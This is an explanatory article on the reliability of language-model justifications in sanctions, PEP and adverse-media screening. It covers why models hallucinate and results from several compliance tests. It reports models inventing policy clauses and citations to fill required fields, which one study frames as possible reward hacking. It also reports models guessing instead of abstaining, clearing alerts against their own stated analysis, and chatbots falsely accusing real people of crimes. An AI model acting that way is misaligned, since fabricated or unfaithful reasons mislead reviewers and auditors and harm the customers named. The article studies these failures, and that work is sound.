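# How reliable are the justifications that language models write in financial compliance screening, and how far does retrieval reduce their errors?

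## What does a language model do in compliance screening, and what is its justification for?

Banks, payment companies and other regulated firms need to know whether the people they deal with are under sanctions, hold public office or appear in news reports about financial crime. To check this, they routinely screen the names of their customers, and of the parties to their customers' payments, against sanctions lists, lists of public officials and news reports. When two names are similar enough, the screening software raises an alert. A reviewer then either clears the alert (closes it as harmless) or escalates it (passes it to an investigator), and writes down why.

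Some firms now give part of this work to a large language model, an AI system that generates text, like the one behind ChatGPT. The model reads the customer's record and the possible match, proposes to clear or escalate, and writes its reasons. These reasons are the justification, which is made up of claims, or single statements that somebody could check, such as a date of birth, a court case or a clause of the bank's policy. Most compliance teams are still working out whether they want language models at all, according to *How LLMs are changing screening*, an article by OpenSanctions, which maintains an open database of sanctioned people and officials. One reason to hesitate is that a model can write equally fluent reasons for right and wrong decisions.

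### Three kinds of screening, and transaction monitoring

Sanctions screening is the most mechanical of the checks. The Wolfsberg Group, an association of large international banks, defines it in its *Sanctions Screening Guidance* as the comparison of one string of text with another. Firms compare their own records with the lists that authorities such as the US Treasury and the European Union publish. They screen customers when the relationship begins and at intervals afterwards, and they commonly screen cross-border payments before the money moves. A list entry often includes a date or place of birth, which helps a reviewer tell the listed person from a namesake, meaning a different person or company with the same or a similar name. The reviewer only has to decide whether the customer is the person on the list.

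The second check looks for politically exposed persons (PEPs), who hold or have held a prominent position, such as minister or senior judge. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets the standards against money laundering, applies the same requirements to their relatives and close associates. FATF warns in *Politically Exposed Persons (Recommendations 12 and 22)* that commercial databases of PEPs are not enough to meet its requirements. A match normally leads the bank to look at the customer more closely. FATF describes these extra checks as preventive, and a match does not imply that the customer has done anything wrong.

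In adverse media screening, the reviewer compares a customer record with prose rather than a list. The Wolfsberg Group's *Negative News Screening FAQs* define negative news broadly, as public information that a firm would consider relevant to managing financial crime risk. An article may give an age, a town and an occupation where a sanctions list would give a date of birth. Even when the article is about the right person, the reviewer still has to judge whether it matters. The customer may be the plaintiff, the source may be a gossip blog, and the case may have reached any stage from allegation through investigation and charge to conviction. The Wolfsberg Group treats that stage as one of the two main things a firm must decide about when it sets up its searches, along with which crimes to look for. A justification in adverse media work therefore usually has to include more claims than one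 in sanctions work, and more of them depend on how someone interprets a text.

Transaction monitoring looks for patterns of behaviour, whereas payment screening looks for names. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026) describes how a rule, threshold or statistical detector raises an alert over activity such as a rapid movement of funds, an unusual counterparty, or structuring, which means splitting a large sum into small transactions to avoid notice. A reviewer then checks whether the pattern has an innocent explanation. The evidence is mostly amounts, dates and sequences of transfers, but the first review and the written record are similar to those in screening, so tests of language models on monitoring alerts are relevant to screening too.

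### The path of an alert

*Enabling Self-Improving Agents to Learn at Test Time* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the screening process at TikTok Pay, the payment service of the video platform TikTok, where the researchers used a language model to check new customers. One example, with fictional personal details, begins with an application from Siti Aishah binti Hamid, a Malaysian born on 12 May 1985. A retrieval system searches the risk lists and returns a record for Aishah Hamid, alias Siti Hamid, a Malaysian politically exposed person born in May 1985, and the two records together form the alert.

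The steps so far don't require a language model. Ordinary software can score how similar two names are and raise an alert when the score exceeds a threshold. The firm's choice of threshold matters a good deal, because if the software misses a listed person, no human or machine will review the case.

Next, in first-line review, the model receives the two records and decides whether they match. In the illustration, its preliminary answer is a potential match. Its stated reasons are that both names contain "Aishah" and "Hamid", that "binti Hamid" means "daughter of Hamid" and may be missing from a shortened name, and that the nationality and the month and year of birth agree. It rates its confidence as moderate and asks a human expert whether the month and year are enough for an official of this rank when the list omits the day. The expert answers that they are and confirms the match.

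Matches are rare, making up only 156 of the 11,846 real cases that He and colleagues used. Human experts needed about 12 minutes per case, or nearly 2,400 hours in total, and spent almost all of that time on people who merely resembled somebody on a list. This workload is a strong commercial argument for using a model.

Huyut (2026), in *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?*, shows more exactly what goes into the model and what comes out. The test used real British and European sanctions lists with synthetic customers, some of them listed persons under the spellings a Turkish bank would record (Abdurrahman for Abd al-Rahman, for instance). For each alert the model received

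- a bank policy of 291 words,
- the customer's name, date of birth and nationality,
- the full list entry, with every alias and recorded date of birth.

The model had to return an assessment of the name (same, variant or different), an assessment of the date of birth (match, minor discrepancy or conflict), a decision and a reason. The policy allowed it to clear an alert only on clear evidence that the customer was someone else, and a difference in nationality was not enough. When the model's reply was unreadable, the alert went to the next level by default. Compliance staff call the first review level 1 and the investigator's review level 2. The investigator starts from the escalated alert and the reasons attached to it.

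In this arrangement, other software retrieves the records, and the model makes the decision and writes the justification. A firm can also add a second model, as OpenSanctions does when deciding whether two entries in its database describe the same person. One model acts as the analyst, and another is instructed to look for reasons to distrust the analyst's proposal. If they disagree, the pair of entries goes to a human. One such pair described two Austrian deputy councillors with identical titles and a similarity score of 0.97. The match failed because one record listed the village of Schlins and the other listed Schruns. The second model is a kind of verifier, which is any rule, model or person that checks claims against their sources.

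### How retrieval grounding works

On its own, a language model writes from what it learned in training, which does not include the bank's customer file or last week's newspaper. Retrieval grounding, also known as retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), gives the model such documents when it writes. Software first builds an index by splitting the documents into passages and converting each passage into an embedding, a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then converts the question in the same way, finds the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's, and places them next to the question in the prompt, the text that the model receives. The model writes an answer from these passages and cites the ones it relied on.

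Chernakov, Jafarnejad and Frank (2026), in *An Agentic LLM Framework for Adverse Media Screening in AML Compliance*, built a pipeline for screening news about a person. It takes the top ten web results for the person's name and splits the pages into overlapping passages so that facts at the boundaries aren't lost. For each document, the model gives three scores from 0 to 1, each with a written justification: how confident it is that the document describes a person of that name, how negative the description is, and how risky the activity is. A last step combines the scores and justifications into one overall score with a summary. The model therefore writes justifications for both the individual scores and the overall score, and the summary is partly based on the model's own earlier justifications.

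Torres and colleagues give every item of evidence a fixed identifier, whether it is a policy excerpt, a field in the customer record or a set of transactions. They require the model to cite these identifiers for each major claim. A reader can then check the claim against its source.

### Who relies on the justification, and what a mistake costs

The first person to read a justification is often a second reviewer. Many firms follow a four-eye rule, under which two people must approve a decision, and the second can save time by reading the justification instead of the underlying file. Quality staff may read it next. The Wolfsberg Group distinguishes checks made before the outcome is final from checks on closed alerts, and recommends testing closed alerts for missed true matches. Auditors and supervisors may read the justification much later, when the written record is most of what remains of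 the decision. Torres and colleagues note that regulators increasingly expect firms to be able to trace closures as well as escalations. From July 2027, European rules will also allow customers to ask for an explanation of certain automated decisions and to challenge them.

A model therefore has to justify its decision as well as get it right. *Can AI spot AML red flags?* (Randall, 2026) reports on L1 AML Bench, a test in which models review monitoring alerts. A model passes only if it makes the right escalation decision and leaves an accurate, defensible record.

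False clears and false escalations have very different consequences. A false clear closes an alert that should have gone further, and nobody reviews the case again unless a quality check happens to select it. In sanctions work, it can let a listed person through, which breaks the law. A false escalation passes a harmless alert to an investigator, who may catch the error but loses time, and the customer may wait for an account or lose it. At TikTok Pay, a match typically prevents the account from opening. For public officials, such delays and refusals conflict with the purpose of the check. The Council of Europe's *Politically exposed persons* states that the check is not meant to keep such people from financial services or to presume that they are criminals.

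A justification can do harm even when the decision is right. Suppose a model correctly escalates an alert but gives an invented crime as the reason. The investigator clears the customer, but the sentence about the crime stays in the file. Torres and colleagues include earlier cases and investigators' notes among the evidence their system can retrieve, so a system like theirs could retrieve a false claim from one review as evidence in the next. Such files can also become public. OpenSanctions recalls the 2023 leak concerning the politician Nigel Farage and the British bank Coutts, in which phrases like "disingenuous grifter" appeared alongside financial facts.

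### True, supported, faithful

A hallucination is a claim that the model presents as fact but that is false or has no basis in the evidence it was given. A claim is supported if it follows from the source the justification cites for it. A justification is faithful if it states the reasons that produced the decision. People often confuse three separate questions: whether a claim is true, whether the cited source supports it, and whether it drove the decision.

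A model might justify clearing an alert by writing that "the customer was born in 1985 and the listed person in 1962" and citing the customer's passport. Even if both dates are correct, a passport contains only its holder's date of birth, so the claim about the listed person is true but unsupported. If the model instead cited the list entry for the second date, and a typing error had made that date wrong, the claim would be supported but false. A reviewer who compared the justification with its sources would notice the missing support but not the typing error.

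Faithfulness is a property of the justification as a whole, and a justification can be unfaithful even if every claim in it is true. In most of the alerts that one model in Huyut's test wrongly cleared, the model had correctly assessed the name as a variant of the listed name and the date of birth as compatible. The policy required escalation on those findings, so something other than the model's analysis settled the decision. Anyone who compared the fields could see that contradiction. But if a model reports a conflict of dates and clears an alert that it would have cleared whatever the dates were, a reader can't tell from the justification. Torres and colleagues look for such cases by changing a fact in the input, for example by removing a high-risk counterparty, and checking whether the decision and the cited evidence change with it.

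### The Lindqvist case

Peter Lindqvist, an invented customer of an invented bank, is a shipping director born on 14 March 1971. Two news articles contain his name. According to the first, from May 2019, prosecutors charged Peter Lindqvist, 39, a Malmö fuel trader, with a $2.4 million invoice fraud. According to the second, from 2021, they dropped the charges.

The bank's language model reviews the alert and writes that the customer "was convicted in 2019 of a 24 million dollar fraud". It also writes that the bank must escalate the case under "policy section 4.2", but the bank's policy has no such section.

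## How does a model come to write a false or unsupported justification?

A language model learns to write by predicting which words are likely to come next, and likely words can form a false statement. For example, "was convicted in 2019 of a 24 million dollar fraud" reads like many real news reports and compliance files, but it may be false of the customer being screened. How developers then train and score the model, and the form in which a bank asks for an answer, affect whether the model states that information is missing or makes it up. Researchers have studied these causes mostly with general knowledge questions, case law and scientific literature, so their findings apply to compliance screening only by analogy.

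### Rare facts and likely text

During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns from an enormous collection of text to give every possible next word a probability. If the collection repeats a fact often, the true continuation becomes much more probable than the rest, but if the fact is missing, the model still assigns probabilities and favours continuations of the right form. In one test, researchers asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of the computer scientist Adam Kalai and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

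Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), who give this example in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that pretraining leads to such errors even when the training text contains no mistakes. Their proof compares writing with sorting. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them true and half of them plausible but false. A language model can sort the pile by accepting every statement to which it gives more than a certain probability. A model that rarely writes falsehoods must give them low probabilities, so it should also sort well. It follows that a model that sorts badly will also write falsehoods, at a rate with a lower limit:

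share of false statements written ≥ 2 × share of statements wrongly sorted − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid answers to a question, and E is the number of plausible wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the real frequencies, and pretraining tends to keep it small. V/E is also small for a birthday, which has one right date and 364 wrong ones. If the training text never mentions a person's birthday, sorting valid statements from wrong ones is no better than chance, so the sorting error rate is one half. Doubling that rate gives one, which means that a model that names a date will almost always be wrong.

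The share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text gives an estimate of how much is missing from it. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Capital cities appear often, and models rarely get them wrong. Most bank customers appear rarely, if ever, so a model may have learned a great deal about a sanctioned oligarch but nothing about a shipping director called Peter Lindqvist.

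In *Deficiency of Large Language Models in Finance*, an early study of hallucination, Kang and Liu (2023) mainly measured this weakness of memory. They asked models to expand financial acronyms without giving them any documents, and GPT-4 got 82.5% right. When asked for past share prices, two small Llama 2 models were off by more than $6,000 on average, while GPT-4 declined to answer. Some of GPT-4's other mistakes were outdated answers, such as the stock symbol of a company that had left the exchange. These scores are now of historical interest because hallucination rates have fallen substantially and a screening model normally works from records in its prompt.

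A model that has the records may still misread them. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one, even though the word was in its prompt. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) argues that even with perfect retrieval, a model may misinterpret the facts it receives or fail to resolve a conflict between them and what it learned in training.

### Why models guess

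After pretraining, developers train the model further, partly to stop it from inventing things. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests work against this. Most tests award one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so any guess with some chance of being right scores higher on average than admitting ignorance. Students guess in exams for the same reason. Of ten popular tests the researchers examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. Developers use such scores to choose training data and methods, and so favour models that guess.

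The later version of the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026), compares two OpenAI models on 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly, while GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly and declined to answer the rest. o4-mini ranks first on accuracy, but a compliance team would surely prefer GPT-5-mini.

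Larger and newer models do this too. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, reached a record accuracy of 57% on a knowledge test by the firm Artificial Analysis. But when it lacked the right answer, it gave a wrong one nearly nine times out of ten, according to the website Live in the Future.

Kalai and colleagues propose to penalise wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses L points, a guess with probability p of being right scores p − (1 − p)L on average, which is positive only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). With a penalty of 9 points, a model should answer only when it is more than 90% sure. In screening, the model can escalate an alert instead of answering "I don't know", so a bank could instruct it to clear an alert only above a stated level of confidence. Xing, a critic of the proposal quoted in Futurism's *Cure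 Worse Than the Disease*, accepts that it may suit critical business systems, where a hallucination costs far more than the extra computation.

However, a model that has been told the penalty can still misjudge how likely it is to be right. The researchers announced penalties of 3 and 9 points to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, which were among the strongest models at the start of 2026. The *Nature* article reports that all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering.

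Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, argue that the root of the problem is the transformer, the type of neural network on which these models are built, rather than scoring. They say a transformer always computes a next word and has no mechanism for withholding one. A low probability means that a phrase has few precedents in the training text, not that it is false. On this view, better scoring can reduce guessing, but eliminating it requires an outside component that checks each claim against a body of established facts and blocks the answer if the check fails. They report that such a component prevented every false answer in their experiments.

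GPT-5-mini wrote "I don't know" on 63% of the questions, which counts against the strong form of this argument because it shows that a transformer can learn to do so. Ackermann and Emanuilov would call that just another learned pattern. The pattern would still help a bank if it appeared on the right questions, and there is some evidence that it can. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarises research in which larger models estimated their chances of being right reasonably well on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. The practical advice about outside checks holds up better. Software could quickly establish that the bank's policy has no section 4.2, but it would have more trouble checking "convicted", because no database of established facts covers every local court case.

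It is still uncertain how much the scoring contributes. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026), a review of the evidence, treats it as one of five hypotheses. It calls for experiments that train models under randomly assigned rewards and compare their fabrications, useful answers and needless refusals on the same questions. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* adds that rewards for expressing uncertainty won't help when a model has learned something false and is confident in it.

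### When the form requires a reason

A screening model usually has to give a reason even when the evidence is thin. Huyut's test required one for every alert, and Torres and colleagues require a citation for each major claim.

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) reports the closest experiment, though it did not involve compliance. Naboulsi put 900 questions about US case law, science and medicine to twelve versions of open models, some only pretrained and others trained further. A third of the questions were about things that don't exist, so any source for them had to be invented. When the prompt asked for citations, the models with further training invented far more of them, while the pretrained models showed no such increase. The two changes differed by 47.8 percentage points. Asking for a longer answer had a weaker effect than asking for citations, by 28.4 points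 in Naboulsi's corrected analysis and 12.6 in the preregistered one.

One possible explanation is that training rewarded answers that look well sourced, because the people or programs that grade them seldom check the sources. Naboulsi built a simple grader that considered only the visible features of citations, and it preferred the output of the further-trained models 86% of the time, largely because they cited more. Naboulsi considers this explanation possible but unproven, since models that simply followed the instruction would produce the same result. Under either explanation, if a bank requires a policy clause in every justification, the model may invent one to fill the field.

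Models may not answer "insufficient evidence" even when they are allowed to. In Naboulsi's experiment, a line permitting the models to abstain led to almost no abstentions, though these models were fairly small. Naboulsi also cites a test of stronger models on science problems, in which more elaborate instructions raised abstentions from zero to 27.3%. A bank that adds this option therefore needs to test whether its own model uses it.

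A claim invented to fill one field can also affect the next. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* cites evidence that models reach worse answers when their reasoning contains wrongly extracted facts, although they sometimes catch and correct the mistake. The risk is greater in a pipeline like the one Chernakov and colleagues built, where the final summary draws on justifications the model wrote earlier. If one of these justifications reports a charge as a conviction, the model may repeat the error in the summary without checking the article again.

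### The errors in the Lindqvist justification

Researchers commonly distinguish text that contradicts its source from text that adds something the source doesn't contain. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, call these intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination. The Lindqvist justification has both, since "convicted" contradicts the article and "policy section 4.2" is an addition. Sorting errors by what they get wrong is more useful to a compliance team, because that determines whether an error pushes towards a false clear or a false escalation. The bank's model did not write the last two statements in the table, but it could have. The example of merged sources assumes an extra article about another trader.

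| Error | False or misleading statement | What the sources contain | Pushes towards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Allegation turned into conviction | "was convicted in 2019" | Prosecutors charged a man in 2019 | False escalation |
| Wrong amount | "24 million dollar fraud" | $2.4 million | False escalation |
| Wrong person | The customer is the accused man | The customer was 48 in May 2019, the accused 39 | False escalation |
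| Invented policy rule | "policy section 4.2" requires escalation | No such section | False escalation |
| Omitted later outcome | No mention of 2021 | Prosecutors dropped the charges | False escalation |
| Inference beyond the text | "The accusation was baseless" | Dropped charges, with no reason given | False clear |
| Merged sources | "A court convicted Lindqvist in 2021" | A charge against Lindqvist, and another trader's conviction | False escalation |

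Nobody can determine the exact cause of an error from the finished text, but some causes are more plausible than others. Reports of fraud charges and fraud convictions use mostly the same words, and a summary has to compress them. Once the summary has mentioned a name, a year and a fraud, "convicted" is a likely next word even if the article uses "charged". The opposite error, describing a conviction as an allegation, would make a guilty customer look safer and a false clear more likely.

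The wrong amount may have a more mechanical cause. Models process text in tokens, which are chunks such as a word, part of a word or a few digits. Kalai and colleagues attribute the miscounted letters in "DEEPSEEK" to tokens, and a model could lose a decimal point in a similar way. Here the error makes the fraud look ten times larger. An error in the other direction could make a serious case appear to fall below the amount at which the bank acts.

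A model can mistake one person for another simply by giving a matching name more weight than a conflicting age. Alansari and Luqman list this kind of confusion among the causes of contradictions. According to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*, ChatGPT once described a long-serving court reporter as the perpetrator of crimes he had covered, presumably because his name appeared alongside so many crimes. The same error can wrongly clear a listed person if the model attributes a namesake's harmless biography to them.

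The invented rule fits what Naboulsi found about citations. Bank policies usually have numbered sections, so a model is likely to write a section number where the form requires a rule, especially if the prompt contains no applicable rule. A model could just as easily invent an exemption for dropped charges and clear the alert.

An omission is harder to catch than any of these errors because it leaves no false sentence to check. A reader of the justification can't tell whether the search step missed the 2021 article or the model received it and left it out. Leaving out the dropped charges makes Lindqvist look guiltier. If the earlier article had reported a release without charge and the 2021 article a conviction, the same omission would have hidden the conviction.

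Inference beyond the text is the least clear-cut of the errors, since reviewers have to draw conclusions too. Alansari and Luqman point out that extrinsic additions, which go beyond the source, can be true. The inference becomes an error when a model presents its own conclusion as something the source contains. For example, a model that describes dropped charges as "baseless" is guessing, because prosecutors drop charges for many reasons, such as a missing witness. The guess makes the decision to clear look better founded than it is. A guess about motive or concealment could equally push towards escalation.

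A model that merges two sources can write a false justification even when every fact it uses is accurate. *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer* (Forrester, 2026) describes this error in AI search, where true facts about different subjects combine into a false statement about one of them. A check that looks for each word somewhere in the retrieved documents would miss the error, because "convicted", "Lindqvist" and "2021" all appear there. If the fact taken from the second source were an acquittal, the error would make a false clear more likely.

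The errors in the Lindqvist case do not matter equally. If a reviewer changed "convicted" to "charged", corrected the amount, deleted the invented rule and mentioned the dropped charges, the bank would still escalate a customer over somebody else's court case. Only the comparison of ages shows that the alert was probably harmless.

### False accusations against real people and companies

The best-documented false accusations come from a general chatbot and a search engine, not compliance screening systems. They show that models do invent crimes and attribute them to real people and companies, but not how often a screening model would do so.

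When Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT who he was, it falsely answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder a third and received a 21-year sentence. Euronews (2025) reports that the made-up story also included the correct number and sex of his children and the name of his home town. On 20 March 2025 the privacy organisation noyb filed a complaint with Datatilsynet, the Norwegian data protection authority, arguing that OpenAI had broken the European rule that personal data must be accurate.

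Parts of the episode remain unclear. Holmen had asked about his brother earlier in the same chat, and noyb released only a screenshot of the accusation. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen* reports that attempts to reproduce the answer with ChatGPT and four other assistants failed. ChatGPT has since stopped repeating the story, and noyb attributes this to ChatGPT's access to web search. Datatilsynet does not appear to have published a decision.

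The case of Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, is closer to screening because the system had web pages to work from. Late in 2024, customers began to cancel their contracts after reading in Google's AI-generated search summary that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. The Star's *Who pays when AI is wrong?* (2025) reports that the government had never sued the company. According to the company's complaint, discussed in Libertarian Guide's *Large Libel Models*, Google cited numerous sources, none of which reported such a lawsuit. TechHelp's *A court just ruled Google liable for false AI claims* notes that the attorney general had sued other solar-finance companies, so the summary may have merged their case with pages about Wolf River.

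Wolf River sued Google for defamation in March 2025, and the case moved from state to federal court. No judgment appears to be public. In a similar dispute, a German court held Google directly responsible in 2026 for AI summaries that had linked two Munich publishers to fraudulent schemes. ASIS International describes those links as invented, and Google has said it will appeal.

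## How often are the justifications wrong in compliance tests?

No public test appears to have counted the false claims in the justifications of a working screening system. Instead, one company graded the whole record that a model left for each alert, and a researcher at a Turkish bank checked one stated fact in each of thousands of alerts. In other tests, investigators rated drafts, or researchers scored only the decisions. The results differ widely, and much of the difference comes from what the researchers chose to score. In one test, more than half of the right decisions came with an inadequate record, while in another the stated fact was correct more than 98% of the time.

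### Right decisions with inadequate records

The strictest test is L1 AML Bench, which Bretton AI released in December 2026. Fourteen models investigated 79 monitoring alerts, and a pass required both the right decision and a defensible record. Randall reports that Gemini 4 Argon had the highest pass rate, at 43%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon (40%), Claude Opus 5.5 (37%), GPT-6 Astra (34%) and GPT-6.1 Sol (33%).

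Across all the models, 65% of attempts ended in the same decision that human analysts had made, but Bretton AI passed only the 28% that also had an adequate record. Another 37% of attempts reached the right decision with an inadequate record, which means that 57% of the right decisions were inadequately justified. The best model's pass rate was 43%.

A record can be inadequate because it contains a false claim, omits a transaction or contains poor reasoning, so the 37 inadequate records did not necessarily all contain hallucinations. Randall neither breaks these failures down nor explains who graded the records. The analysts who supplied the reference answers may also have made mistakes. Every model failed 24 of the 79 cases, so even a bank that picked the best model for each case would have failed 30% of them. Some of those 24 cases are presumably very hard, and others may have questionable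 reference answers.

For 11 of the 14 models, errors of judgment rather than errors in the data caused at least 70% of the wrong decisions. A model could find the warning signs and still draw the wrong conclusion. The average pass rate fell to 13% when an alert involved ten or more counterparties. If these figures hold up, giving the models more documents would address only the smaller share of these errors.

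Eight of the 14 models missed necessary escalations, the more dangerous error, more often than they escalated harmless alerts. However, Randall does not report how many of the 79 alerts needed escalation, and a set with many such alerts gives models more chances to miss one.

Bretton AI also gains commercially if general-purpose models look inadequate on their own. Its page for prospective customers, *AI-native financial crime operations*, advertises AI agents for alert handling and case narratives, and another agent that judges the quality of the work. The 28% is less trustworthy than the 65% because it depends on how strictly the company graded the records.

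### Reasons that look right

Grading a record is difficult because wrong answers often come with the same kind of reasons as right ones. *AMLworld-Compact* (Nitarach, Ngampornsukswadi and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models on synthetic bank transactions. The models had to decide whether each transaction was part of money laundering and, if so, name the pattern. In one pattern, gather-scatter, criminals collect funds in one account before redistributing them.

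The researchers then searched 1,000 of the written answers for things an expert would expect to find. To pass, an answer had to mention at least two kinds of relevant features, two named laundering patterns and two kinds of structural evidence. Of the 470 answers with the right verdict, 84.5% passed, but so did 56.2% of the 530 with the wrong verdict. More than four in ten of the passing answers had the wrong verdict. A bank should not expect the same share among its own alerts, because the researchers chose the sample to contain plenty of right and wrong answers. But a quality check based on vocabulary would still let many bad justifications through.

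Human graders also had trouble judging structural evidence. Three people graded a separate sample of 28 answers and agreed on this question barely more often than they would have by chance.

The test was seriously flawed because the prompts did not identify the transaction that the model was supposed to judge, and in 324 of 3,753 cases in the larger dataset the transaction was missing from the prompt altogether. The wrong verdicts are therefore weak evidence about the models' reasoning but better evidence about their explanations, since the models wrote expert-sounding reasons about a transaction that the prompts had not identified.

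These models also erred in the opposite direction from most of those in L1 AML Bench. When the prompt contained no worked examples, six of the seven flagged nearly every transaction in that dataset, harmless or not. A bank can't infer from published tests whether its own model will flag too many transactions or too few.

### Correct dates in the sanctions test

Huyut's November 2026 test is easier to interpret, because the way Huyut built the customers determines the right answer to almost every alert and a written policy defines what counts as evidence. Huyut took 7,103 entries from the British and European sanctions lists and created 12,200 customers. Of these, 1,200 were listed persons. Some had the exact listed name, and others had an alias, a Turkish spelling, a different word order or a typing error. Half had a date of birth that matched the list. The other half were supposed to have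 a minor discrepancy that the policy requires reviewers to tolerate, such as a swapped day and month or a year off by one.

The other 11,000 customers were innocent. They included namesakes born at least five years before or after the listed person, people who shared a listed person's date of birth but had a different, similar-looking family name, and a general population.

Software that compared the spellings of names raised 5,823 alerts, and a second version that also compared embeddings of the names raised 7,383. Three open models that a bank could run on its own computers (DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and Gemma-4-31B) reviewed the alerts. Huyut compared the models with a simple rule that cleared an alert if the dates of birth conflicted under the policy. For alerts from the spelling comparison, the rule escalated all the others.

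The models correctly classified the date of birth as a match, a minor discrepancy or a conflict in 98.3% to 98.5% of alerts, which left more than 100 wrong classifications per model. This is probably the closest thing to a measured error rate for a single claim in a screening justification. However, the claim is one of the easiest to get right, because both dates were in the prompt and the model only had to compare them. The figure also covers only the classification, not the free-text reason that the model wrote alongside it.

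All three models saved investigators work. For every 1,000 customers screened by spelling, the rule escalated 24.4 innocent people, while the models escalated between 0.6 and 16.9. The models escalated fewer because they judged names. The rule could not clear an innocent customer who shared a listed person's date of birth, no matter how different their family names were.

### The data error that reversed the safety result

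Before the main test, Huyut registered a definition of safety. A model would pass if the share of listed persons it wrongly cleared was at most 2 percentage points above the rule's, with an allowance for chance. All three models passed.

Huyut then noticed that the rule had cleared some listed persons, even though none was supposed to have a conflicting date. The error came from the program that created the minor discrepancies, which used the 18th whenever changing one digit of the day produced 0 or a number above 28. A person listed as born on the 31st could become a customer born on the 18th, which the policy treats as a conflict. The mistake affected 21 customers.

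The rule followed the policy by clearing these 21 customers, but the scoring counted each one as a miss. The models escalated nearly all of them, against the policy, and the scoring counted those escalations as correct. Once Huyut removed these customers, the rule missed nobody who had raised an alert, while the models missed between 1.6% and 2.2%. Allowing for chance, the true difference could be as large as 2.5 to 3.2 points, depending on the model, so none of the models still met the 2-point limit. The test therefore failed to establish that the models are about as safe as the rule, though it does not show that they are far less safe.

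Wrong clearances were so rare that faulty dates for fewer than 2% of the listed persons were enough to change the conclusion. The error might have gone unnoticed if the test had not included a rule that should have made no mistakes. In the pilot, two faulty customer records had already given the rule a miss rate of 1.8%, but Huyut did not investigate it then.

### Why the models cleared listed persons

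The three models failed for different reasons. The table covers alerts from the spelling comparison and leaves out the customers with faulty dates.

| Model | Listed persons wrongly cleared, out of 1,097 | Model called the dates a conflict | Model called the names different | Model cleared against its own assessment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 21 | 18 | 3 | 0 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 24 | 6 | 1 | 17 |
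| Gemma-4-31B | 17 | 6 | 11 | 0 |

Together the models made 62 wrong clearances. In 45 of them, the model made a false statement about a date or a name. In the other 17, the analysis supported escalation, but the model cleared the alert.

DeepSeek's model was usually right about dates, but its mistakes occurred in the cases where they did the most damage. Of its 21 wrong clearances, 20 involved a minor discrepancy, which it generally called a conflict even though the policy describes such discrepancies as tolerable. Huyut notes that OpenSanctions Pairs, a test on pairs of sanctions records, found the same weakness. A high average can hide this kind of error because most alerts don't depend on a one-digit difference.

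Gemma's model made most of its errors on names, treating a changed word order or a typing error as evidence of a different person. It was also by far the best at clearing innocent customers, escalating only 7 of the 1,653 who had triggered an alert, while the rule escalated 298. Both results may come from its tendency to call two names different.

All 17 contradictions came from Qwen's model. They were rare, since each model's decisions followed its own assessments in at least 98.6% of alerts. But they caused most of the Qwen model's wrong clearances, and a reviewer who read only the reasons would have found nothing wrong. Simple software could catch these contradictions by comparing the assessments with the decision. It would not catch the 45 false statements, because in those cases the decision followed from the model's own mistaken assessment.

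The spelling comparison missed more listed persons than any of the models did. It raised no alert for 83 of the 1,200, whereas each model wrongly cleared 17 to 24. Even a perfect audit of justifications would not find the 83. Most of them had Arabic names in Turkish spelling. The software found only 69% of such names, and adding embeddings raised that to 74%.

The customers in Huyut's test were synthetic, and real typing errors and lists are messier. The models were of moderate size and ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off, so larger models, or the same ones with reasoning on, may do better.

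### Real customers at TikTok Pay

He and colleagues tested their system on real customers, and its error rates were much higher. Using the two records and its general knowledge, GPT-4o found 110 of the 156 true matches at TikTok Pay. When the researchers let it send compliance experts up to 1,000 questions and store the answers, it found 139. With no limit, it sent 3,121 questions and found 147.

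After 1,000 questions, the system still falsely matched about 2,300 of the 11,690 people who were not on any list, so only about one in 18 of its matches was right. He and colleagues give the human experts a perfect score, presumably because the experts' verdicts served as the right answers. If so, the comparison doesn't count any mistakes the experts made.

At 1,000 questions, the system missed 11% of the true matches, against roughly 2% for the models in Huyut's test. Differences between the tests probably explain more of the gap than differences between the models, although GPT-4o dates from 2024. The TikTok Pay records were real, and the system had to declare a match or a non-match, whereas Huyut's policy told the models to escalate whenever the evidence was unclear. Huyut also points out that the TikTok Pay test had no fixed written policy. Without one, it is hard to tell whether a stated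 reason was a valid ground for clearing an alert.

He and colleagues scored their system's verdicts but not its reasons, so a correct match based on an invented detail would count as a success. The system writes out its reasoning for each case, then answers a set of questions about its own assumptions and gaps in knowledge. The expert sees these answers along with the system's question.

### Drafts of suspicious activity reports

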